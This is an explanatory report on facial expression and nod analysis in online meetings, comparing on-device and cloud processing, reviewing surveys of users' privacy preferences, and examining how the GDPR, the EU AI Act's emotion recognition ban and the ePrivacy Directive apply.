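Users still have to trust the chip maker. Someone also has to inspect the software, because attestation only proves which program is running. A program that saved every face would pass the check if it were on the approved list. Researchers with physical access to the machines have also extracted secret keys from some protected processors.

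A small company can rent confidential servers from the large cloud providers. If its tool runs in a browser, however, the company also supplies the web page that checks the server's fingerprint, and it could change that page to skip the check. An installed app that outsiders have inspected gives better protection.

### Which arrangement suits which task?

Georgiou and colleagues advise developers to choose a model that fits the needs of the service rather than the one with the highest test score. They consider compact image models sufficient for many real-time uses on a device, while larger models may need a server or special hardware. The table applies this approach to common tasks.

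| Task | Suitable arrangement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Counting nods during a call | Local | Small models can keep up with every frame |
| Giving feedback on smiles in a rehearsal | Local, using blendshapes | The user can correct obvious mistakes |
| Showing a presenter the mood of a large audience | Local measurement with secure aggregation | The presenter needs only the total |
| Asking a large model detailed questions about a clip | Confidential server | The model needs the picture and may not fit on the device |
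| Improving a model for all users | Federated learning with secure aggregation | The provider needs the lessons from the videos, not the videos |
| Monitoring a driver at night | Event camera with local analysis | Ordinary cameras struggle in the dark |

Recorded research sessions are easier to process on the device than live meetings, because nobody needs the results immediately. On an ordinary processor, OpenFace took two and a half minutes to analyse five seconds of video, so a one-hour session would take 30 hours. If processing time falls in proportion to the number of frames, a researcher who needs only expressions could analyse every tenth frame in about three hours, leaving the computer running overnight. At the common webcam rate of 30 frames per second, that would give three frames per second, enough for most smiles and frowns. A separate head tracker could count nods at the full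 frame rate.

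## Do users prefer local processing, and how strongly?

Some people want facial analysis to run on their own device, but it is much less clear how many do and what they would give up for it, because most researchers have asked about something slightly different, such as where a household gadget stores its data. The answers suggest that people consider the cloud riskier than their own device, but usually care more about who sees the results and for what purpose.

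### What listeners asked for

The most direct request for local processing comes from the trial of *AffectiveSpotlight*, the prototype that picks out expressive listeners for an online presenter. Researchers from Microsoft and Northeastern University first surveyed 175 employees of a large technology company. About 83% said they missed relevant feedback from the audience when they presented online, and they most wanted to see nodding. When they were in the audience, they were less willing to be seen as the audience grew.

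| Size of the audience | Would consider sharing their video |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 5 | 84.5% |
| 5 to 10 | 79.4% |
| 11 to 20 | 64.5% |
| 21 to 50 | 51.5% |
| More than 50 | 45.3% |

The survey asked about ordinary video, so these figures do not measure attitudes to facial analysis. Common reasons for keeping the camera off included a slow connection, background distractions and other people keeping theirs off. The pattern is still awkward for a tool of this kind, because presenters most need help with large audiences, where about half the listeners would stay off camera.

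The prototype joined a Microsoft Teams call as an extra participant and analysed the listeners' video on a server in Microsoft's cloud. It did not add a label such as "confused" to the face it showed, so the presenter had to interpret the expression.

For the trial, 117 people from one technology company met in 14 groups, each with one presenter. The presenters gave three talks of about five minutes. During one talk they saw the listener chosen by *AffectiveSpotlight*, during another a listener chosen at random, and during another the normal Teams screen. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated their awareness of their own performance at 5.5 with the prototype, compared with 4.3 for random choice and 4.4 for the normal screen. They also spoke for longer, 264 seconds on average compared with 202 and 207, and judged their talks more as the audience did. (The paper reports 14 presenters, but several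 of the average ratings for the prototype are only possible with 15 answers.)

The listeners gained less. They did not rate the talks significantly better, and one complained that a presenter kept joking because one or two people found the jokes funny. The prototype showed only 40% of the listeners at least once during a talk, while random choice showed 87%.

In interviews afterwards, a small percentage of participants said they would rather not contribute to the feedback, because they might be doing something else during the talk or found video analysis invasive. Several wanted the emotion sensing to run locally so that no cloud server would analyse their faces. The researchers did not count how many wanted this. Five people would be 4% of the participants, and fifteen would be 13%.

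People who work for a technology company are also more likely than most to know what a cloud server is and to think of an alternative. But the researchers do not report asking everyone about local processing, so other participants may have agreed without saying so. The remark is good evidence that the preference exists, but not of how common or strong it is.

The other participants' willingness to take part also does not show that they were happy with the cloud. The researchers did not tell listeners beforehand how the system worked, since this might have changed their reactions, and people can only show a preference through their behaviour if they know what they are choosing.

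### Does the cloud make people less comfortable?

In *The Impact of Device Type, Data Practices, and Use Case Scenarios*, Bozkir, Bühler and colleagues (2025) surveyed a much larger group, 504 people in the United States and 511 in Germany. The survey covered a related kind of data, eye tracking in augmented reality, which overlays computer graphics on a view of the real world. Participants imagined a personal assistant app on their phone or smart glasses that could infer attributes of the user from eye movements. The researchers asked about 11 attributes, including stress, alertness, depression and sexual preference.

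The scenarios varied in whether the use sounded beneficial, how long the app kept the data and who received it. The possible recipients were the app's cloud, friends, work contacts, employees of the app company and the public. Some scenarios named no recipient, and the researchers treated these as the "device" condition. Participants rated their comfort on a five-point scale.

For ten of the 11 attributes, comfort did not differ significantly between the device and the app's cloud. The exception, sexual preference, may be due to chance. With 11 independent tests at the usual 5% threshold, the chance of at least one false positive is about 43%.

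For all 11 attributes, participants were significantly less comfortable when friends or work contacts could see the data. The same was true of the app company's employees for ten of the attributes. Benefit also mattered for every attribute. For example, an app that used eye movements to help someone organise their work was more acceptable than one that reported their productivity to an employer or school.

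This result is weak evidence that people do not care whether their data stays on the device, because the scenarios in the "device" condition never said that it did. They only left out the words about sharing. A participant might have read that an app on their glasses could determine their stress and would store the data for a month, without being told where. Bozkir and colleagues assumed that people would take this to mean that nobody shared the data, but someone used to ordinary apps could equally have pictured the data on a company's server.

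If many participants did so, the researchers were comparing one cloud with another. The study does show that participants were less comfortable when a scenario named a human recipient, but generally not when it named the app's cloud.

The survey could also have missed a modest difference, because it had about 170 ratings for each combination of recipient, attribute and device. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 1.2 points, the survey would probably have missed a true gap of 0.2 points.

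Facial data may also be more sensitive than eye-movement data. Bozkir and colleagues mention earlier research in which people worried more about facial images and expressions than about eye tracking.

### What people say about storage

When a label does mention the cloud, people see it as a risk. Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues surveyed 1,371 Americans in January 2020 about buying a smart speaker or a smart light bulb (*Which Privacy and Security Attributes Most Impact Consumers’ Risk Perception*). Each participant considered three imaginary products, each with a label that gave one fact about privacy or security and a short explanation. Participants said how the label changed their view of the risk and their willingness to buy.

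The table shows the odds of a favourable answer relative to the odds for a label saying that the company used the data only to make the device work. A value of 10 means the odds were ten times as high.

| Label | Odds of seeing less risk | Odds of being more willing to buy |
|---|---|---|
| Shared with: none | 50.9 | 18.5 |
| Cloud retention: none | 50.9 | 13.7 |
| Device retention: none | 41.3 | 13.2 |
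| Cloud storage: none | 22.2 | 6.6 |
| Device storage: none | 8.8 | 6.0 |

Participants were more reassured by a label saying that a product stored nothing in the cloud than by one saying that it stored nothing on the device. But the two labels had almost the same effect on their willingness to buy, and a promise not to share the data had a much larger effect.

The researchers also tested labels disclosing that data linked to the user's identity was stored. These labels multiplied the odds that people saw more risk by 8.8 when the data was stored on the device and by 6.4 when it was stored in the cloud. The difference could be due to chance, but the results don't support the idea that people worry less when identifiable data is on their own device.

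Wording also made a large difference. "Cloud retention: none" and "cloud storage: none" are close in meaning, but the retention label was about twice as effective in raising the odds of being more willing to buy. That difference is bigger than the one between cloud and device storage, so a survey's result may depend heavily on the promise's wording.

All these labels concern storage rather than processing. A tool can analyse a face in the cloud and delete the video a second later, or analyse it locally and keep a year of scores. The listeners who commented on *AffectiveSpotlight* objected to the cloud analysis itself, so a promise to store nothing there might not have satisfied them.

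In *Toward Transparent IoT Purchases*, Kqiku and Reinhardt asked 565 people in Germany to imagine buying a smart device, such as a speaker, camera or watch. The study covered 57 privacy and security properties, including local processing, and each participant rated the importance of about half of them from 1 to 5.

Alerts when something needs the user's attention, such as an error or suspicious activity, had the highest average score, 4.38. Encrypted passwords and secure connections came next at 4.35, and collecting only necessary data scored 4.32. Information about which companies receive the data scored 4.20. The lowest averages were 2.76 for help with informing guests about data protection and 2.89 for accounts for several users.

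Kqiku and Reinhardt do not mention local processing when they discuss the most and least important properties. Buyers seem to like it without putting it first. The researchers also told participants only that the device "preferably" processes data locally, so someone who wanted a firm guarantee may not have rated it highly.

The low score for informing guests is a reason to be careful about applying these results to meetings. Participants rated the devices from a buyer's point of view, and many who dismissed the features meant for other people said they lived alone. In a meeting, the person on camera is more like the guest, and the host who chooses the tool may not give that person's interests much weight.

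### Does it matter whose cloud it is?

Some of the German participants cared a lot about which cloud held their data. One wanted to "remain master of the house", and another did not want data stored in the United States. Kqiku and Reinhardt conclude that buyers see encryption as a minimum standard, but want to choose the storage location and cloud provider themselves.

Brandimarte, Gutmann and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Concerns and Willingness to Adopt AI Products*, tested the effect of server location in an experiment with 1,734 people from the United States and Europe. Participants read about Smart-Scan, a fictional AI app that would use their emails to help them write better messages. The researchers randomly varied whether the app stored the data in the European Union, the United States or Hong Kong.

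People were 8 to 11 percentage points more willing to use the app if the servers were in the EU than if they were in Hong Kong. A server in the participant's own jurisdiction raised willingness by another 4 to 6 points, although a separate analysis found this preference to be significant only among Americans. Giving participants more detail about the privacy risks had no significant effect in the main analysis.

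Willingness varied much more between people than between servers. The versions of the scenario explained only about 2% of the variation, and adding age, gender and attitudes to privacy, risk, trust and AI raised this to 30%. A tool that satisfies the average user may therefore still be unacceptable to a sizeable group with strong views.

Every version of Smart-Scan used a remote server, so the experiment did not test how people would respond to an app that kept everything on their laptop. Participants' responses to location may also have reflected other things, such as trust in a government or its laws. Still, the result suggests that people can care where their data goes even when no human recipient is mentioned.

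### What happens when privacy costs something?

Survey respondents can call a feature important without having to pay for it. People also tend to overstate what they would pay when a purchase is imaginary, a problem known as *hypothetical bias*. In *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?*, Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues tried to avoid this bias by giving participants a reason to answer truthfully.

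They told participants that they could receive a discount coupon for a new smart speaker or smoke detector with a price of $60. Each participant then chose between pairs of coupons. One coupon was always worth $35, for the version of the device that the participant liked less. The other was for the version they preferred, and its value fell from $35 to $10 in steps of $5. Someone who still took the preferred device with a $25 coupon, but switched when the coupon fell to $20, valued the improvement at between $10 and $15. The researchers said that they would pick one row at random and honour the participant's choice, so a false answer could leave someone with a coupon they did not want. (There was no new device. Everyone received a $10 bonus and an explanation.)

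The 130 participants in this part of the study compared three ways of handling cloud storage: identifiable data, de-identified data with no link to the person, and no cloud storage at all. They were willing to pay an estimated $13.31 more for de-identified storage than for identifiable storage, the largest amount for any improvement in the study. They were willing to pay $6.41 more for no cloud storage than for identifiable storage. (These amounts are relative to a reference comparison with an estimated value close to zero.)

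Participants thought a device with no cloud storage was less risky than one that stored de-identified data in the cloud, but they valued the device with cloud storage $7.54 more, mainly because they wanted the cloud's functions. One participant liked being able to save information away from the device.

This result may not apply to meetings, however. Someone who buys a smart speaker accepts some risk in return for the functions. When a server analyses a listener's face, the presenter gets most of the benefit, as the trial of *AffectiveSpotlight* showed. A listener who gains nothing from the cloud has little reason to accept even a small risk. The smart speaker buyer is more like someone who rehearses a talk with a coaching app and wants to compare recordings on several devices.

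Ul Haque and Khan (2025), in *Investigating Users’ Decision-making for Data Privacy Controls*, told 265 Americans that they could enter a lottery for a $29.99 indoor security camera or smart light bulb. Along with the device, a winner could have either a year of extra privacy controls or cash ($9.99, $19.99 or $29.99, depending on the group). The controls let the user delete data from the cloud, opt out of sharing with other companies, and stop the manufacturer from using the data for anything except making the device work.

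| Choice | Camera (129 people) | Light bulb (136 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy controls | 46 (36%) | 22 (16%) |
| Cash | 78 (60%) | 98 (72%) |
| Did not enter the lottery | 5 (4%) | 16 (12%) |

More than a third of the camera group gave up cash for privacy, over twice the share in the light bulb group. In an earlier study, *Effect of Device Risk Perceptions and Understandability of Data Management Features*, Ul Haque and Khan (2023) asked 159 people how much they would hypothetically pay for the same controls and found no significant difference between the camera and the light bulb. The later result suggests that people may distinguish more carefully between sensitive and less sensitive data when they have something to lose, though the two studies also differed in size and method.

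The 60% who took the cash may still have cared about privacy. The controls left the camera's data in the cloud, so they offered less to people who did not want it there. Some may also have objected to paying for protection they thought the manufacturer should provide for free. All the participants had said they would be willing to try such a device, so the sample probably excluded the people most opposed to a camera at home.

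Participants who knew more about privacy technology chose the controls more often when the alternative was $29.99 than when it was $9.99, while those who knew less did the opposite. This difference is hard to explain, but it fits the earlier finding that people with more technical knowledge value such controls more because they understand them better. Employees of a technology company may therefore have stronger preferences about data processing than the general public, which is relevant to *AffectiveSpotlight*.

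Ownership is an even less reliable guide to what people want. In the survey about labels, 93% of those asked about smart speakers were at least slightly concerned about the data the devices collect, yet 54% had one at home. Only about half of those with a speaker had bought it themselves. The rest may have received it as a present or live with someone who wanted it. Merlo's systematic review, *Context-Contingent Privacy Concerns and Exploration of the Privacy Paradox*, describes a more general gap in research on why people apply different standards of data protection in different contexts.

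Behaviour in meetings is even harder to interpret, because an employee who keeps the camera on may accept the analysis, not know about it, or worry about how leaving the meeting would look.

### Do people understand "on-device"?

Someone who asks for local processing may want the video to stay on their laptop, or may want nobody else to see the results. Processing the video on the device does not restrict who sees the results, as the HireVue example showed.

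Studies of similar terms suggest that people may misunderstand them. Emami-Naeini and colleagues asked their coupon participants to define the terms on the labels before seeing an explanation. For identifiable cloud storage, 53% of the definitions were wrong. The term was meant as a warning, but many people thought it meant that only they could access the data, by logging in with their own details.

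Explanations help, but some people misread or overlook them. In the survey about labels, 21% of those who saw a label about control over storage on the device answered a simple question about it incorrectly, despite the plain explanation beside it. In the lottery study, 69 of 341 people failed a true-or-false check about the two data plans they had just seen, and Ul Haque and Khan excluded them from the results.

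Misunderstanding also affects how much people will pay. Coupon participants who correctly defined the terms in a comparison valued the improvement at about $4 more than those who defined none correctly. A weak preference for local processing in a survey could therefore mean that people don't care about it, or that they don't know what it would do for them.

Disbelief can also make users' answers look like indifference. Kqiku and Reinhardt found that some participants gave low ratings to information about data practices because they thought manufacturers "lie anyway" or because they could not check the claims. These people may want their data to stay at home as much as anyone, but a label saying "processed on your device" would do little to reassure them.

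People also make assumptions when a company doesn't disclose its practices. In the final part of the coupon study, 50 participants compared smart speakers that differed only in their privacy and security labels. They were willing to pay about $23 more for a speaker with no information than for one whose label described poor practices. Their comments showed that they expected a manufacturer that gave no information to have much the same practices as others on the market.

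This makes the weakness in Bozkir and colleagues' survey more serious. If people assume normal industry practice unless told otherwise, those in the "device" condition may well have assumed that the app used a cloud server. It also means that a provider of meeting software may lose little by not saying where it analyses faces, even if users would object if they knew.

### The place or the people?

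A questionnaire can ask separately about where data is processed and who receives it, but in practice the two often go together. Bozkir and colleagues' participants seemed to think of the app's cloud as a machine, and it bothered them much less than human recipients did. But cloud services have human staff, as the examples of AWS and Meta's smart glasses showed. Participants who knew this might have rated the cloud more like the scenario in which the app company's employees could see the data. Some of the apparent indifference to the cloud may therefore come from not knowing about these staff.

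Local processing can also matter less than what happens to the results. For example, an employee's laptop could count her nods, delete the video and send her manager a monthly score. Alternatively, a server could count them, delete the video when the call ends, and show the speaker only the total for 40 listeners. The laptop gives better protection against a breach at the provider, but the evidence on recipients and purpose suggests that many employees would prefer the server because their manager would never receive a score.

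None of the studies described here offered participants a choice between local and cloud processing. An experiment could test this preference by describing the same meeting tool to four groups, changing only where it analyses the video and whether the manager or only the person on camera sees the results. The researchers would need to describe each arrangement plainly and check that participants understood it before asking how comfortable they felt with it. If moving the analysis from a server to a laptop raised comfort by half a point, for example, and withholding the results from the manager raised it by two points, it would be fairly clear that who sees the results matters more to users than where the video is analysed.

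Asking participants to use the tool would show how strong the preference is. For a listener in a meeting, the drawback of local processing is probably the trouble of installing a program, a laptop that runs hot, or a less accurate count, rather than a subscription fee. Researchers could invite people to a real online talk and let them choose between a cloud tool that starts with one click, a local tool that takes two minutes to install, and no analysis at all. The third option is essential because without it, someone who objects to any measurement of their face would be counted as supporting local processing.

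## How does European law treat expression and gesture analysis, and does local processing change that?

Since February 2025, employers in the European Union may not use AI to infer emotions from employees' faces, with narrow exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The ban applies even if employees consent or the software runs on their own laptops. Employers may still count nods, but they must follow other rules, some of which depend on whether the count leaves the device.

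Three laws matter most. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers nearly all handling of personal data by organisations. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, regulates AI systems mainly according to their purpose. The ePrivacy Directive protects phones and computers from unwanted access, and is the reason for cookie banners. Much of the detail comes from official guidelines, which courts do not have to follow. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on the AI Act's bans, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

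### Two meanings of "biometric data"

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from technical processing of someone's bodily or behavioural characteristics and that allows or confirms their unique identification. The numbers a phone stores to recognise its owner's face are a clear example. Article 3(34) of the AI Act uses nearly the same wording but omits the identification requirement. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) explain that the Act also aims to cover systems that use such data for other purposes, including emotion recognition.

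A minute of head angles from Ruth, the website tester, is therefore biometric data under the AI Act even if nobody could recognise her from it. The words in her emails are not biometric data, so the Act's rules on emotion recognition do not cover software that infers her mood from them. The rules do cover software that infers her mood from her typing rhythm, which is a behavioural characteristic.

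The GDPR's definition of biometric data applies less clearly to movement data. A count of three nods doesn't identify anyone, but a stored series of expression values might, since researchers matched about half of unnamed clips to the right speaker. If "allows" in the definition means that somebody could identify the person from the data, such a series may be biometric data even when nobody has tried to do so.

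Article 9 of the GDPR, which restricts the use of especially sensitive data, covers biometric data only when the purpose is to identify someone uniquely. Counting nods does not have that purpose. But if a provider later used the stored facial landmarks to work out who was in an unnamed recording, Article 9 would apply to that use.

Article 9 also covers health data, so an app like FacePsy, which looks for signs of depression, needs explicit consent or another of the article's exceptions. The article does not list emotions, so a provider that labels Ruth "sad" can argue that it holds no sensitive data, but it cannot argue this if it labels her "depressed".

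### When does an expression become an emotion?

Article 3(39) of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as one intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. Recital 18, part of the explanatory text before the articles, excludes detecting "readily apparent expressions, gestures or movements", unless the system uses them to identify or infer emotions. It also excludes detecting physical states such as pain and fatigue.

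The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, give examples of what counts as emotion recognition. Software that counts how often a broadcaster's news presenters smile at the camera does not qualify, but software that infers that a presenter is happy does. The table applies the Commission's approach to typical outputs of a video analysis tool.

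| Output | Emotion recognition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Smiling" | No | The Commission gives this example |
| "Nodded twice" | No | A head movement is a readily apparent gesture |
| "Tired" | No | Fatigue is a physical state |
| "Happy" | Yes | The Commission gives this example |
| "Showing an angry attitude" | Yes | The Commission does not let providers avoid the rule by calling an emotion an attitude |
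| "Bored" or "interested" | Yes | The Commission's examples for work and education include both |
| "Engagement 64 out of 100" | Probably | The score usually stands for interest or attention |
| "Agrees" | Unclear | Agreement may be an opinion, an attitude or an intention |

This distinction is almost the same as the one between observation and inference in a tool's pipeline. The entry on attitudes is a problem for providers that rely on a disclaimer like AWS's, because labeling someone as showing anger seems to count even if the label describes only the face.

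The law firm Hogan Lovells advises care in deciding whether an inferred state is an emotion or an intention. The software that Suen and colleagues trained to estimate job applicants' honesty is hard to classify, because honesty is not an emotion, though a plan to deceive the interviewer is arguably an intention. The ban in Article 5(1)(f) mentions only emotions. The Commission interprets it as also covering intentions, based on a definition elsewhere in the Act, but a court could disagree.

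The Act determines a system's intended purpose partly from the provider's sales material, so advertising can also affect how a system is classified. A nod counter sold as a way to "see how your audience feels" could count as an emotion recognition system, even if its code stays the same.

### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions. The Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include this ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*. The ban applies to both the provider that sells a system for this use and the host that uses it, and it has no exception for consent.

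The European Commission interprets "workplace" broadly, including virtual spaces and protecting contractors, trainees, volunteers and job applicants as well as employees. One banned example, software that monitors a team's emotional tone from the voices and images in hybrid video calls, is very close to an audience-reaction tool. The ban applies even though such software is usually meant to help, for example by preventing conflict.

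A company that used *AffectiveSpotlight* in staff meetings would therefore probably break the law. The prototype displays no labels, but it looks for confusion when choosing whom to show. Recital 18 does not list confusion among its emotions, but the Commission says the list is not exhaustive.

The rules for call centres depend partly on whose emotions the software infers and who sees the results. A call centre may track anger in its customers' voices, for instance to help employees cope with difficult calls, but it is not allowed to use webcams and voice analysis to track its employees' anger. It may let employees use emotion recognition for their own training, as long as it does not share the results with human resources staff and the results cannot affect promotion or any other part of the working relationship.

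Schools likewise may not use emotion recognition to infer whether pupils are interested or paying attention. Someone learning a language at home may use an app that reads emotions, but a school may not require its students to use it. The ban does not cover eye tracking to detect cheating in an online exam, unless the software also infers anxiety from the eyes.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The Commission limits "therapeutic" uses to certified medical devices and "safety" uses to protecting life and health, which excludes preventing theft. An employer may not monitor general stress or wellbeing, but may check for stress or poor concentration in someone who handles dangerous chemicals if this is strictly necessary. The employer may not reuse that data to judge the person's work.

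Two of the Commission's examples are hard to reconcile with the rest of its guidelines. It says that identifying whether a person is sick is not emotion recognition, but it also says that a system to detect depression or burnout at work remains prohibited. Perhaps the best explanation is that such systems usually infer emotions first. The Commission also accepts emotion recognition that helps autistic employees or improves accessibility for people who are blind or deaf. That could help a blind presenter who wants to know how colleagues are reacting, but it is unclear whether the software would need certification as a medical device. Announcing that a listener nodded avoids this question because it isn't emotion recognition.

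### Which duties apply already?

Emotion recognition outside work and education is generally legal, but the Act classifies it as *high-risk*, along with systems that qualify for the medical and safety exceptions. High-risk systems must meet requirements for things such as risk management, documentation, accuracy and human oversight.

An amendment called the Digital Omnibus on AI entered into force on July 27, 2026, and postponed these duties. Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems* gives the new date for biometric systems as December 2, 2027, sixteen months later than planned. According to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the amendment did not postpone the duty to inform people about emotion recognition.

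| Rule | Who has to comply | Start date | In effect in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work and in education, Article 5(1)(f) | Provider and host | February 2, 2025 | Yes |
| Duty to inform people about emotion recognition, Article 50(3) | Host | August 2, 2026 | Yes |
| High-risk requirements for emotion recognition | Mostly the provider, partly the host | December 2, 2027 | No |

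The Commission's documents conflict on whether all legal emotion recognition is high-risk. Article 6(3) of the Act exempts systems from high-risk classification if they perform only a minor task, such as sorting files before a human assessment. The draft guidelines of May 2026 assume that some emotion recognition could qualify for this exemption. Two months later, the European Commission (2026) stated in its transparency guidelines that all emotion recognition is high-risk unless it is prohibited. *Part 2 AI Act Articles 50(3) and 50(4) Transparency Obligations*, an analysis by the law firm William Fry, interprets the Act the same way.

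The disagreement may affect few products, because the filter is not available to systems that profile people. Profiling means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as someone's behaviour, health or interests, so a tool that gives each customer a mood score is profiling. A provider that relies on the filter must write down its reasons and register the system in an EU database, and authorities can penalise it for misclassifying the system to avoid the rules.

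A system that counts nods can be high-risk under the AI Act even if it doesn't infer emotion. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers' performance and behaviour, so from December 2027 a system used to rank employees by how often they nod will have to meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.

The host has to tell everyone exposed to emotion recognition, including children, that it is in operation. An on-screen notice, an icon or a spoken announcement is enough if it is clear, accessible to people with disabilities and given by the time the exposure begins. This duty also covers recordings that the host analyses later, so someone who films interviews now and runs the software next month has to tell the participants too.

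The GDPR requires the host to explain why it uses the system, but Article 50(3) does not. Giving notice does not make the analysis legal. The duty to give notice also applies to software that estimates age or gender from a face, whether or not that software counts as high-risk. An optional age estimate in a smile counter could therefore require a notice.

### Who is responsible when the software runs locally?

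None of these AI Act rules depends on where the model runs. Local processing can help indirectly, for example by keeping training results away from human resources staff, but software that infers employees' emotions for a manager is illegal whether it runs on a laptop or a server.

The EU's workplace ban on inferring emotions may allow a less private design while prohibiting a more private one. The European Commission says that a crowd-control system can measure the general mood of a place without inferring any individual's emotions, but that a system looking for angry faces does infer them. By that reasoning, a model that labels a whole scene as positive or negative might escape the ban, although it needs everyone's picture in one place. A system in which each laptop infers its own user's emotion and adds it to a total, so that no one sees an individual result, would probably still be banned.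 The Commission was writing about stadiums and airports, so it is uncertain whether the same reasoning applies to meetings. Counting nods on each laptop avoids the problem because it does not involve inferring emotions.

The GDPR also applies to local processing, because it covers any automated operation on personal data, even measuring a face for a few milliseconds in a laptop's memory. Someone is usually responsible for that operation as the *controller*, the person or organisation that decides why and how to process the data.

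An employer that tells its staff to run a nod counter is a controller even if it never receives the counts. The Court of Justice held in a similar case in 2018 that the Jehovah's Witnesses community could be jointly responsible for notes its members took while preaching door to door, even if it had no access to them.

The provider's position depends more on the design. A cloud provider that analyses video on the host's instructions is a *processor*, which handles data for a controller under a contract. If it also uses the video to train its own models, it becomes a controller for that use. A provider that ships local software and receives no data is more like a camera manufacturer, which isn't responsible for its customers' photographs. But the 2018 ruling leaves some doubt, because it shows that a company can be responsible for data it has no access to.

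The GDPR mostly exempts private users. It does not apply to someone who rehearses a wedding speech at home with a coaching app, because that is a purely personal activity. The exemption probably does not cover rehearsing a sales pitch.

### What do Articles 25 and 35 require?

Under the GDPR's principle of *data minimisation*, controllers may process only the data they need for their purpose. Article 25 requires them to build this principle into the system and its default settings, taking into account the risks, the cost and the available technology. By default, the system should collect only the data it needs, keep it only as long as necessary and limit access to people who need it.

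Article 25 is the GDPR's strongest support for local processing, although it does not specifically require it. Small models can track a head on an ordinary computer, so a host who uploads video just to count nods would struggle to justify the upload as necessary. The case for local processing is weaker for detailed questions that only a large model can answer. Article 25 also binds the controller, not the company that wrote the software, so a host has to look for a suitable product or ask the provider to change an existing one.

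Article 25 also applies to the data a local tool keeps. If a user needs only a count of smiles, an app that saves Google's default landmarks has a data minimisation problem even if the file never leaves the laptop.

Article 35 requires a *data protection impact assessment* when processing is likely to create a high risk for people. The controller describes the processing, considers whether it is necessary and proportionate, assesses the risks and decides how to reduce them. In 2017, Europe's data protection authorities listed nine criteria for identifying high-risk processing and advised that meeting two is usually enough to require an assessment. The criteria include scoring people, monitoring them systematically, using new technology and processing data about people in a weak position, such as employees.

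An employer that counts its staff's nods will usually show at least two of these signs, wherever the software runs. The assessment should list local processing as a safeguard because it removes the central store of faces, though managers are still just as likely to misuse the counts.

### What changes when a result leaves the device?

The ePrivacy Directive treats local processing most favourably. Under Article 5(3), anyone who stores information on a user's device, or accesses information already there, needs the user's consent unless they do so to transmit a communication or it is strictly necessary to provide a service the user explicitly requested.

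*Guidelines 2/2023 on Technical Scope of Art. 5(3) of ePrivacy Directive* (2023) explains how the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, interprets Article 5(3). The rule does not apply to an app that uses the camera strictly inside the device. It can apply once software sends information from the camera, or anything derived from it, back over the network, and the EDPB says explicitly that producing the result locally does not avoid this. The protection extends to a laptop provided by someone else, such as an employer.

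Sending a nod count to a server therefore counts as access to the listener's device, just as sending the video would. The same is true of the disguised numbers used in secure aggregation, because the rule protects all information on the device, even if it identifies no one. Even the usage data that Google's MediaPipe toolkit sends to Google could require consent, since Ruth's laptop can count her nods without sending it.

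The separate consent requirement for accessing a person's device may not cover a more intrusive arrangement, in which a host's laptop analyses the incoming video of a call, because the laptop may not access the listeners' devices. The GDPR and the AI Act still apply.

Some lawyers think the EDPB has gone too far. Mondaq's *EDPB reiterates its broad reading of the cookie rule* (2023) criticises the board for counting information as stored even if it is only briefly in working memory. On that reading, nearly everything that appears in a browser or app, including an ordinary banner advertisement, is stored information. The article also questions the board's authority, because other regulators enforce the directive in some member states. The EDPB made only minimal changes in its revised guidelines of October 2024.

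This dispute affects even a strict local tool, because the browser has to download the model and store it for a while. Ruth asked for the tool, so the exception for requested services probably covers the download. But if a listener's browser loads an audience counter because the presenter wants one, the listener hasn't requested it.

### Proposed changes to the GDPR

In November 2025, the Commission also proposed changes to the GDPR as part of a broader package. Lexgo's *The Digital Omnibus GDPR update* explains that one change would add an exception to Article 9 for biometric verification, but only if both the biometric data and the means of checking it remain exclusively under the person's control. The exception would cover unlocking a phone with face data stored on the phone, but not reading an expression, because that does not verify anyone's identity.

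The EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* reports that the board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions, welcome this exception. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, both bodies also want the text to make clear that organisations should verify people by less intrusive means where reasonable. The exception would give local control of biometric data a legal advantage under Article 9, but a nod counter does not need it and an emotion recognition tool could not use it.

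A more controversial Commission proposal could matter more for derived data. Whether information counts as personal would depend more on who holds it and whether that holder can identify the person. Both data protection bodies object, according to National Law Review's *Towards a Contextual Concept of Personal Data Under the GDPR* (2026). A provider that receives nod counts under random codes could more easily argue that the GDPR does not apply to it. The host could not argue this if it had a list linking the codes to participants.

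### Nods counted for a presenter at work

Suppose a company in Vienna uses a nod counter in its monthly staff meeting. Each listener's laptop counts their nods and sends the number to a server, and the presenter sees only the total.

The tool is not emotion recognition as long as it reports nods, so the workplace ban and the AI Act's duty to inform do not apply. The closest official example is the broadcaster that counts its presenters' smiles. A presenter using the tool can conclude from 40 nods that people agree, because the Act regulates the software's inferences, not hers. If the provider replaces the total with "audience 70% enthusiastic", based on each listener's face, the company is probably breaking the law.

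The GDPR still applies. The company is the controller, so it needs a legal basis and has to tell the listeners what it is doing. It will probably also need an impact assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, notes in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* that a system outside the AI Act's bans may still be illegal under the GDPR.

The ePrivacy rule may be the hardest to satisfy. On the EDPB's reading, the company needs each listener's consent because the count leaves the laptop and the listener did not request the service. Data protection authorities doubt that employees can usually consent freely to something their employer wants. The company would have a better case that consent was free if the counter were off by default and nobody recorded who had switched it on.

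### The same count shown only to the person nodding

Ben, one of the listeners, wants to know whether he looks attentive in meetings. His laptop counts his nods, shows him the number and deletes it when the call ends.

Local processing makes a real difference here. The ePrivacy rule on access does not apply if the tool sends no usage data or other results. If Ben chose the tool himself, the company is probably not a controller, because it has not decided why or how to process his data. Ben may not be able to rely on the exemption for personal activities, since he is at work, but he processes only his own data. If the company supplied the tool for staff training, it is a controller and must comply with the GDPR, though it will have much less to put in its impact assessment.

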